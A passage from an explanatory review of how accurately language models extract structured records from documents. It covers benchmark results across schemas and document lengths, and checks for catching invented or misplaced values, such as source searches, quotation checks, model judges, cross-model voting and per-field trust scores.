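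Newer models did not do much better than older ones. Overall, GPT-4.1 got 78.3% of the values right, GPT-5 got 76.9% and GPT-5.4 got 79.8%. Two open models, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-35B, were slightly ahead of all three. On Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, a later version of the ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 82.0% of the values right and 54.2% of the records perfect, GPT-5.5 gets 79.5% and 46.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 gets 78.7% and 42.4%. The published scores don't show whether these models are all about equally good at the task or whether exact-match scoring prevents better reading from raising the scores.

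Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched off wherever the provider allowed it. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro always reasons to some extent, which may have helped that model. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview does too, and it got only 77.3% of the values right.

### Schemas with hundreds of fields

Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (February 2026) has 35 PDF documents of five types. Annotators spent 68 hours filling in the gold answers, which contain 12,867 values. Six models received each document with its schema but no demonstrations: GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

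| Documents | Fields in the schema | Valid outputs | Fields right, counting invalid outputs as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Resumes | 31 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 12 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

No model produced a valid record for any of the financial reports. In 19 of the 42 attempts, the model returned nothing usable, and in 20 it put a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON does not allow. A more tolerant parser might have read many of those 20 records. The lack of valid records therefore shows a failure of format, and it is unknown how many values in the rejected records were right.

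Several other failures had little to do with how well the models read the documents. All 20 invalid outputs for the credit agreements came from the two Claude models, because Anthropic's service accepted PDFs of at most 100 pages. The low score for sports results partly reflects strict scoring of nested lists, in which a difference in structure can cause a whole list of athletes to be marked wrong even when most of the individual values are right.

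Contextual AI reports that the models got 4.6% of all fields right. The financial reports contain 84% of the fields, and without them the figure is 28.0%. In the valid outputs alone, 72.9% of the fields were right, but those outputs came mostly from the easier documents.

The researchers also repeated the test with each provider's schema enforcement switched on. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, partly because all three providers rejected the resume schema. Where a provider accepted the schema, enforcement could help a great deal. For example, GPT-5.2's score on the research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

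By July 2026, some systems could return a record for a schema of 369 fields. LlamaIndex's separate *ExtractBench*, published that month, has 370 documents, 35 of which have schemas with more than 150 fields. The largest schemas, for federal tax returns, have over 1,300. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can open files, write programs and check its own output. With GPT-5.5, it returned a record for all 35 documents and had an average F1 of 90.3%. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open model that had to answer in one call, also returned all 35 records and had an average F1 of 87.8%.

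Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of them, even for a wage statement with 152 fields. Success with large schemas therefore depends heavily on the system and the limits its provider sets. However, the 90.3% figure is not directly comparable with Contextual AI's figures, because the two benchmarks use different documents and scoring rules, and LlamaIndex gives credit for fields that a system correctly leaves blank.

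### Long documents and missing records

LlamaIndex also compared 14 systems on documents of different lengths. The systems were models called once with the document and the schema, coding agents, and commercial extraction services. The table gives F1 by document length for six of them, and precision and recall for the longest documents, all in percent.

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 | Over 50 | Precision, over 50 | Recall, over 50 |
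|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one call | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 83.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, one call | 77.4 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 71.2 | 33.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

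On long documents, most of what Gemini 3.5 Flash returned was right, but it returned only about a quarter of what the documents contained. It typically read a list correctly but stopped before the end. The problem was worst in tables with more than a thousand rows, where every model scored below 10% when called only once.

Two services stayed above 90% on the longest documents. Only LlamaExtract, which LlamaIndex sells, did so at all three lengths. Just 20 documents have more than 50 pages, so a few failures can move these averages considerably.

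Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano are also not the strongest models in their families, and LlamaIndex tested the larger ones in a single call too. GPT-5.5 had an overall F1 of 88.7%, compared with 74.9% for Nano, but Gemini's Pro model scored 78.2%, slightly below Flash. The three Claude models scored only about 30%. Rejected documents, which count as zero, probably explain this, since Claude Code reached 87.1% overall with Opus 4.8.

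Long documents remained difficult even with more reasoning. micro1 tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their maximum reasoning settings, along with four extraction services, on 225 documents averaging 358 pages and about 88,700 values each. It reports that the main difference between systems was whether they could finish at all. At five tokens per value, the output for an average document would take more than 440,000 tokens, far more than a model normally writes in one reply. LlamaIndex notes that Reducto commissioned this benchmark, and Reducto's own service was among those tested.

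### Omitted values and invented ones

In the Structured Output Benchmark, GPT-5.4 left out only about 1% of the fields, but 20% of the values did not match the gold answer. Singh and colleagues give examples of invented details but do not count how many errors were inventions rather than misreadings or rewordings.

Contextual AI defines omission and hallucination separately in its scoring method but publishes no count of either. Its prompt may also lead the model to guess, because it calls for "all the required information" and includes no instruction for when the document lacks some of it.

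LlamaIndex's prompt tells models to use null for missing fields. In its results, a large gap between precision and recall means that a system dropped whole records, as Gemini did. But for a single field, inventing a value for a blank, misreading a value and omitting one all lower precision and recall equally. The researchers call inventing values for blank fields the typical failure on dense forms, but give no rate for it.

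One of their examples led to both kinds of error. It is a payment notice from Medi-Cal, a public health insurance program in California, and it leaves the status field for each service blank. GPT-5.4 Nano filled this field with a section heading and entered the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as the name of two patients. The extraction service Datalab filled the status field with the status of the whole claim. Claude Code correctly left it empty but omitted the amounts allowed for the services. The values that Nano and Datalab entered in the blank field came from the page, so they were misplaced rather than fabricated.

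*RxScribe Bench* (2026), which uses Indian outpatient prescriptions, separately measures how many absent fields a model leaves blank, and counts any value in such a field as a fabrication. It also measures how often the model attempts clearly legible fields, because a model that left everything blank would otherwise get a perfect score on the first measure.

If the results varied between models as widely as they did in Usman's test with unseen replies, a developer could learn little about any one model from an average over current models.

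### One demonstration and five ways to ask

*LLMStructBench* is the closest of these benchmarks to the email experiments. It has 995 workplace emails, such as sick-leave requests and reports of computer problems. GPT-4o wrote them from finished records, and people checked the results. The researchers tested 22 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and used GPT-4o for reference.

They compared five setups. Three included the schema and one demonstration in the prompt, and four used software to enforce either valid JSON or the full schema. The table gives totals across the models. The columns for perfect and unusable records count outputs, while the other two count individual errors.

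| In the prompt | Enforced by software | Perfect records | Wrong values or extra keys | Missing values or keys | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No schema or demonstration | Valid JSON | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| No schema or demonstration | Schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema and demonstration | Nothing | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema and demonstration | Valid JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
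| Schema and demonstration | Schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

When the prompt included the schema and a demonstration, enforcing the schema almost eliminated unusable outputs and more than halved the number of missing values and keys. But the number of wrong values and extra keys rose by nearly half, and slightly fewer records were perfect.

Part of that rise comes from how errors were counted, because an output that a program can't read has no values to mark wrong. Enforcement made 1,579 such outputs readable, and about four errors in each would account for the whole increase. Enforcement probably also caused some new errors. GPT-4o made errors in 473 emails without it and 555 with it, while the number of emails with a missing value fell from about 44 to 28. This is consistent with GPT-4o filling in fields it would otherwise have left out, but the researchers did not check whether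 the additional wrong values were invented.

The emails are supposed to contain every value in the gold answer, so the benchmark is not designed to test what a model does when an email lacks the value for a field. There may be exceptions, since one of the printed schemas has a field for an equipment borrower's ID, and the email printed with it gives no ID.

The researchers conclude that setup matters more than model size. This is true of Phi3 3.8B, which got about 1% of the emails completely right with the prompt alone and 30% when software also enforced the schema. But size mattered a lot among the smaller models. With the prompt alone, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 98 of the 995 emails completely right, and the 12-billion-parameter version got about half. Even GPT-4o and the largest Gemma 3 made at least one error in nearly half of the emails. These models date from 2024 and 2025,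 so newer ones may do better.

### GPT-3.5 against its successors

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with 11 later models. The models read notes on 100 patients at a clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. For each note, they answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The prompts gave detailed rules for answering but no demonstrations. The study appeared in June 2026, but the researchers ran the models in 2025.

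| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.2% | 0.535 | 0.938 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.0% | 0.959 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 0.957 | 0.903 |
| o1 | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.948 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.955 | 0.970 |

Precision and recall here refer to the "yes" answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed few of the true "yes" cases, but nearly half of its "yes" answers were wrong. The scores imply that it wrongly answered "yes" to about 40% of questions whose correct answer was "no", compared with under 2% for o1. Most of the later models in the table more often made the opposite error, answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes". Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed a fifth of the true "yes" cases.

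The clearest example is the question about sarcoidosis, which GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly 45% of the time, while every other model was almost always right. In another part of the study, the physicians classified only four of the 100 patients as having sarcoidosis, so nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on this question must have been reports of sarcoidosis in patients who did not have it.

The model may have given a wrong "yes" because it misread the note or misapplied the long list of rules, rather than because it invented something. But the result is consistent with the genetics and booking studies described earlier, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo also returned too much. It suggests that some of the errors in the 2023 email experiments came from a weakness that is less severe in later models.

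The three physicians in the study had an average accuracy of 96.2%, about the same as the best models. They also set the gold answers by consensus, which probably raised their scores. The researchers refined the prompts on GPT-4o, which may have favored OpenAI's models.

Yes-or-no questions are also easier than most slots in a template. gpt-oss-120b was 91.1% accurate when choosing one of seven disease categories, although the researchers had not refined that prompt separately.

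Other comparisons between 2023 and 2026 are much less direct. The email prompt relied on demonstrations, while the 2026 benchmarks mostly provide a schema without demonstrations. Many of their documents are also far longer than an email. Any gap between GPT-5.4's scores and the GPT-3.5 models' scores on the emails therefore reflects differences in the tasks and scoring as well as in the models. The low reasoning settings in the Structured Output Benchmark could also make current models look worse than they are in normal use.

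Commercial interests are another reason for caution. LlamaIndex's own product came first in its benchmark, and Singh and colleagues included their own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth of 21. A company that designs a test can choose documents and rules that suit its product, though this doesn't make the scores wrong. Other systems' poor results on long documents are easier to trust where separate tests agree. Both micro1 and LlamaIndex found that some systems fail to finish, but both tests involve companies that sell a remedy.

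### Tests from later in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the figures above do not show the limit of what current models can do. The errors in later studies mostly involve deciding which values belong in a record and which belong together. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (November 2026) tested leading models on complete research papers. The models did better on simple extraction than on tasks that required them to combine several related fields, such as a study's population, method and result. A model can copy each of those correctly and still attach a result to the wrong group of patients. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, which tested GPT-6.1-Sol, the wrongly listed software flaws were a similar error in deciding what belongs in the record.

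## How can wrong values be caught before they are used?

A program can catch many fabricated values by searching the source text for each value, or for a passage that the model quotes as evidence. This search takes little compute, but it misses values that the model copied from the text into the wrong field. To catch those, a person or another model has to check what the text means. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the second model may miss some of the first one's errors, and no check catches every error. In a 2026 project on cancer reports, about 5% of the values that had passed an evidence check were still wrong.

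### Checking the format and trying again

After a model returns a record, a validation program compares it with the schema. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the program can repeat the request with the error message attached. In *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) extract data on solar cells from research papers this way and allow up to three retries. The comparison takes almost no compute, but every retry is another call to the model, usually with the whole document in the prompt.

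Schema validation catches format errors and the few wrong values that the schema forbids. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used a model to extract traits such as light needs, size and toxicity from descriptions of about 410,000 species. Most traits had a fixed list of permitted values, and the numeric ones had a permitted range. The model produced 6.8 million values, and the check against these lists and ranges rejected 9,546, or 0.14%. A separate evidence check rejected more than a hundred times as many.

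Retries can cause fabrication. If a model omits a meeting time because the email gives none, and the retry prompt includes an error about the missing time, the model may invent one to pass the check. A retry is safe only if the field can be null.

### Searching the source text

The simplest evidence check is to search for the value itself. Shabih and colleagues search each paper for every number the model extracted and delete those they cannot find. Because researchers write numbers in different ways, an efficiency of 21.3% also passes if the paper has "21.30", "21%" or "0.213", and 0.548 volts passes if it has "548", the same voltage in millivolts. Accepting these variants prevents false alarms but makes accidental matches more likely, since a long paper may well contain the number 21 for some other reason.

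Searching the source text for a value does not work when the model has to derive that value. The date 2006-10-26 in the airline template appears nowhere in the news report, so a search would wrongly reject it. Many developers therefore ask the model to quote the text that supports each value, and a program searches for the quotation instead. For the airline date, the model could quote "effective Thursday".

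Three projects from 2026 report how often this check failed. Wang required an exact match. In *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues ignored differences in case and spacing. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b answer 53 questions about each of 24,588 abstracts on sarcoma, a group of cancers, with up to three attempts per question. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) accepted quotations at least 80% similar to the text.

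| Source texts | Rule for the quotation | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Species descriptions | Exact match | 15% of the values offered |
| Sarcoma abstracts | Match apart from case and spacing, within three attempts | 0.3% of all questions |
| Climate papers | At least 80% similar | 7.7%, or 1.4% without text about tables and figures |

The sarcoma figure looks low partly because most of the questions had no answer in the abstract, and an empty answer needs no quotation. It would be roughly 1.4% as a share of the values the model gave. The retries probably account for much of the remaining difference from the species project, but Reichenpfader and colleagues do not report how many quotations failed at first and passed later.

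A failed quotation doesn't prove that the value is wrong, because the model may have found the right value and changed a word while quoting. In the climate project, the failures mostly involved tables and figures, which software often garbles when it converts a PDF to text, so some of those quotations may have been accurate. The project still counts them all as hallucinations.

The filter in the species project may also have let through some quotations that did not match the source text. Wang checked 5.4 million stored records and found an exact match in only 90% of them, although the filter should have rejected the rest. In a sample of 100 records that excluded safety-related traits, the quotation supported the value every time. But the source texts were species descriptions written by another language model, so a record can be wrong about the plant even when it matches its source.

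### Blanks instead of retries

When a check fails, Reichenpfader and colleagues return the answer to the model with the error message. The model can then keep a wrong value and supply another quotation, and any real passage from the abstract will pass. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026), which collects public data on how batteries age, leaves the field blank instead. It first searches the web page that hosts a dataset, then consults the accompanying paper for fields that are still blank or doubtful. It also forbids the model to use outside knowledge, such as guessing a battery's chemistry from the name of the dataset.

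Zhu and colleagues define a hallucination as a value given for a field that should be blank because no source states one. For example, the invented email "Please join us on Tuesday in Room 5 to discuss the budget" gives no time, so filling the time field with "10:00" would be a hallucination. So would filling it with "Tuesday", even though that word is in the email. "Room 12" in the room field would be an incorrect extraction, because the email does give a room. Zhu and colleagues expect their check to turn most hallucinations into detectable failures, but they don't report how many values it rejected.

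In the sarcoma study, medical reviewers checked the model's answers for 100 abstracts, which included 1,115 values. They found that 56 of these values were wrong, and all 56 had passed the evidence check. For 34 of them, the right answer was a blank, so they would count as hallucinations under the battery project's definition. For the other 22, the abstract gave a different value.

Most of the answers about sex, age and treatment were right, but only 27 of the 39 answers about the original tumor's location were. Reichenpfader and colleagues explain that a genuine quotation may describe a different tumor, or a period of time counted from the wrong starting point. The reviewers did not look for values the model had missed, so the study doesn't measure how many correct values the pipeline left out.

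The study used a separate request for each question about each abstract, totaling 1.3 million requests and almost 1.2 billion tokens. Searching for the quotations required negligible computation by comparison.

### The checks applied to the meeting email

The table shows what would happen to five outputs for the invented email. The prompt's demonstration describes a different meeting, on Friday at 3:30 in Room 12. The searches look for the value itself.

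| Output | Schema check | Search of the current email | Search of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence of prose | Caught | Not needed | Not needed |
| 10:00 as the time | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| Room 12 as the place | Passes | Caught | Passes |
| "Tuesday" as the time | Caught only if the field requires a clock time | Passes | Passes |
| No date | Passes if the field is nullable | Nothing to search for | Nothing to search for |

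A program that searches the whole prompt for an extracted value will accept "Room 12" because it appears in the demonstration. LangExtract avoids this by searching only the input text for each extraction. The search also has to cover the complete value, since a search for "Room" alone would accept any room.

Searching the source for a quotation is weaker than searching for the value in one respect, because a real quotation may not contain the value. For example, a model could give 10:00 as the time and quote "Please join us on Tuesday" as evidence, and the quotation would pass. For values that should appear word for word, a program can also check that the quotation contains the value. That would catch 10:00, but it would not catch "Tuesday" given as the time, since that word is in the quotation.

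The largest group of sampled errors in the email study, 42%, was real values in the wrong place. A search would have missed these errors and wrongly flagged "Shelley's office", a correct rewording of "your office".

A misplaced value can sometimes be caught by checking it against other fields in the record. A solar cell's efficiency in percent, under standard light, equals its current density times its voltage times its fill factor, divided by 100. With a current density of 24, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80, the efficiency is 21.1%. If a model takes a fill factor of 70 from another cell in the same paper, the calculated efficiency is 18.5%. A search would find both fill factors in the paper and miss the error, but Shabih and colleagues discard any record whose calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. Similarly, a meeting record's weekday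 can be checked against its full date, but its attendees can't be calculated from other fields.

### Asking whether the quotation supports the value

For most slots, checking the meaning requires a reader, and a language model can do the job. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims and the quotations offered for them, gives a model judge four possible verdicts. The judge also has to copy the words that support the claim, or state that it found none. Applied to the quotation "Please join us on Tuesday in Room 5", the verdicts might be:

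| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The meeting is on Tuesday in Room 5 | Fully supported |
| The meeting is on Tuesday at 10:00 | Partially supported |
| The budget is due on Tuesday | Not supported |
| The meeting is not on Tuesday | Contradicted |

The third claim reuses a word from the quotation but attaches it to something else. A text search cannot detect this error, but the judge's instructions explicitly cover it. A template makes the check easier because each slot can become a short claim, such as "the meeting starts at 10:00".

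### A second look by the same model

An early version of this check asks a model about its own answers. In *GPT-NER*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had text-davinci-003, the older model from the email study, mark names in sentences and then answer a yes-or-no question about each one. In one example, the sentence is about a rare Hendrix song that sells for $17, and the question is whether "Hendrix" is a location. The prompt can include demonstrations of correct yes and no answers. The check requires one extra call for each marked name, and it can remove wrong names but can't find missing ones.

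The gains were small. On news articles, F1 rose from 0.900 to 0.909, and the share of marked names that were wrong fell from 11.5% to 10.2%. On a more varied collection of texts, F1 rose from 0.817 to 0.822, and the share of wrong names fell from 20.8% to 20.1%. The model therefore confirmed most of its mistakes. Recall also rose slightly on both collections. Deleting names cannot raise recall, so some of the improvement must have another cause.

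These tests used a retired model, and newer models are probably better at checking. But a model that misinterprets a category during extraction is still likely to misinterpret it when it checks its answer.

### Agreement between models

Models from different companies are trained on different data, so they may make different mistakes. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, using reports about 30 patients with multiple sclerosis. Three models each filled in 18 fields per report, 540 values in all, and the researchers kept a value only if at least two models gave it. The table gives the number of errors for some fields.

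| Field | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | o3-mini | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last brain scan | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Other medicines | 5 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Current immunotherapy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Previous immunotherapies | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Walking aid | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| All 18 fields | 58 | 60 | 52 | 36 |

Requiring two models to agree removed almost a third of the errors that the best single model made. At least two models agreed on all but three of the 540 values, so the method left few gaps.

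The models tended to make the same mistakes. The agreed answer was wrong for 36 of the 540 values. If the mistakes had fallen at random, at least two models would have been wrong on only about 17 values, and they would not always have given the same wrong answer. Voting did not help with current immunotherapy, and for previous immunotherapies it did slightly worse than o3-mini alone. For walking aids, an earlier round had shown that models confused reports that don't mention an aid with reports of patients who don't need one. A vote can't correct errors about missing information if most of the models make the same assumption.

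Poser and colleagues reviewed the 36 and counted only eight as real errors of content. In the other 28, the models had often read the report in a defensible way that differed from the reference answer, or given a slightly different date. The researchers had refined the prompt on the same 30 reports, so the method might do worse on new ones. Using three models roughly triples the cost, but processing the 30 reports in a batch still cost less than a dollar.

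Asking one model several times is less informative. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared ways of telling right values from wrong ones in fields that GPT-4o extracted from scanned invoices. About a quarter of the extracted values were wrong. Each method was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

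| Source of the score | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average log probability of the value's tokens | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.744 |
| Trained program using 40 signals | 0.928 |

Generating five answers cost five times as much as generating one and was barely better at catching wrong values than using token probabilities. Kumar's explanation is that many errors come from problems in the document, such as a blurred digit or a confusing layout. A model can confidently misread a blurred digit the same way every time.

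The trained program also uses a comparison that takes less compute, between the same model's answers to two differently worded requests. Asking for the value of each field tends to produce made-up values for absent fields, while asking what values the document contains tends to miss inconspicuous ones. For the meeting email, the first request might return 10:00 while the second returns only Tuesday, Room 5 and the budget, and the mismatch would flag the time.

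Adding the second request raised AUC from 0.911 to 0.928. Many of the other signals measure the quality of the scan, so they wouldn't help with an email. The program also needed more than a thousand fields labeled as right or wrong for training, and the test had only 267.

### A trust score for each field

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, developed a method that needs no training data. Their system, CONSTRUCT, sends the source text, the schema and the finished record to a checking model five times, with a different prompt each time:

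1. One prompt asks for arguments that the record is wrong, then for a score for the whole record.
2. Two prompts ask for a score for every field, one as a number and one on a scale from "certain" to "likely incorrect".
3. Two prompts ask for a list of doubtful fields and a score for the whole record. Each listed field gets 0.1 and each of the others 0.9.

A field's trust score is the average of its scores from the last four prompts. The five calls run at the same time, so they don't take much longer than one. Removing any one call made the system 3% to 6% worse at ranking errors, and adding more calls improved it by less than 1%.

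The system also scores the whole record by taking the harmonic mean of the field scores, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. Suppose the meeting record gets 0.95 each for the date, place and agenda, and 0.05 for an invented time. The ordinary average is 0.73, which looks acceptable. The harmonic mean is 4 / (3/0.95 + 1/0.05) = 0.17, so one bad field is enough to mark the record as doubtful. CONSTRUCT averages the harmonic mean with the whole-record scores obtained from the prompts.

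The printed examples include errors that a text search would miss. From a message about a "sex education seminar", GPT-4.1-mini extracted "sex" as a person's sex, which scored 0.05. In a sentence about a company selling "its stake in us", the model marked "us" as a location, which scored 0.19. It also invented the identifier OBJ-000001 for an insured object in a claim that mentions none, which scored 0.25. GPT-4.1-mini also did the checking, so a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes when prompted to look for them.

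Goh and Mueller tested the system on outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and on four datasets. For every model and dataset, it was better at ranking wrong records below correct ones than token probabilities or an ordinary model judge. On single fields, it consistently outperformed both a judge that scored all fields in one call and one that used a separate call for each field. They show the size of these differences only in charts.

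Scoring each field separately saves reviewers a lot of reading. On a dataset of personal information with 56 fields per record, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the records entirely right. Without field scores, a reviewer would have to search more than half of the records for one or two wrong values each.

Both researchers work for Cleanlab, which developed the system, and they tested it on datasets they had written or corrected themselves. Kumar notes that CONSTRUCT does not account for scan quality, but did not test it on the invoices.

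### Wrong answers in the benchmarks

Goh and Mueller made their own datasets because they had found major errors in the gold answers of every public benchmark they examined for this kind of task. They give these examples:

| Benchmark | Text | Gold answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | An examination date of 18/01/1960 | Date of birth | The text gives no date of birth |
| Financial news | Two sentences about buying a company's assets | "Assets" marked in only one | Inconsistent labels |
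| Lease contracts | A five-year lease with its start dates | "Five years" as the end date | A duration in place of a date |

The birth date in the first row is a real value in the wrong slot, the same error that models make.

Errors in the gold answers do extra damage in tests of error detection. Suppose a model correctly leaves the birth date blank, but the gold answer wrongly counts the blank as an error. A detector that gives the blank a high trust score is then marked as missing an error, while one that wrongly distrusts it gets credit for catching one. Enough bad gold answers could therefore make a good detector score lower than a poor one.

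Goh and Mueller do not report what share of the gold answers was wrong, so readers can't use their examples to correct published scores. To clean two of the datasets, they removed ambiguous fields and inspected disagreements with leading models. This probably made the gold answers more accurate, but may also have made the task easier than it is with real documents.

### Deciding which values a person should check

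A score becomes useful when a developer sets a threshold, accepts the values above it and sends the rest to a person. Zhu and colleagues express the result as a formula:

errors left, as a share of all values = share accepted automatically × error rate among those accepted

Suppose a program accepts 800 of 1,000 values and 2% of those are wrong. Then 16 values, or 1.6% of the total, are undetected errors, and a person has to check the other 200. Raising the threshold for acceptance leaves fewer errors but more values to check. Zhu and colleagues set stricter thresholds for the fields that matter most, such as a battery's chemistry. In a calendar, the time of a meeting might deserve a stricter threshold than its agenda.

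Someone also has to check a sample of the accepted values to find their error rate. A threshold that works for invoices may not work for emails, and a new model can change the error rate without changing the scores.

The formula also assumes that the person makes no mistakes. In the multiple sclerosis study, neurologists made 11 real errors in the same 540 values, compared with eight in the agreed answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reichenpfader and colleagues warn that reviewers who see a model's answer first may be inclined to accept it. In the battery project, reviewers see each value beside its quotation and source. With that layout, a reviewer can quickly see that "Please join us on Tuesday" does not support a value of 10:00.
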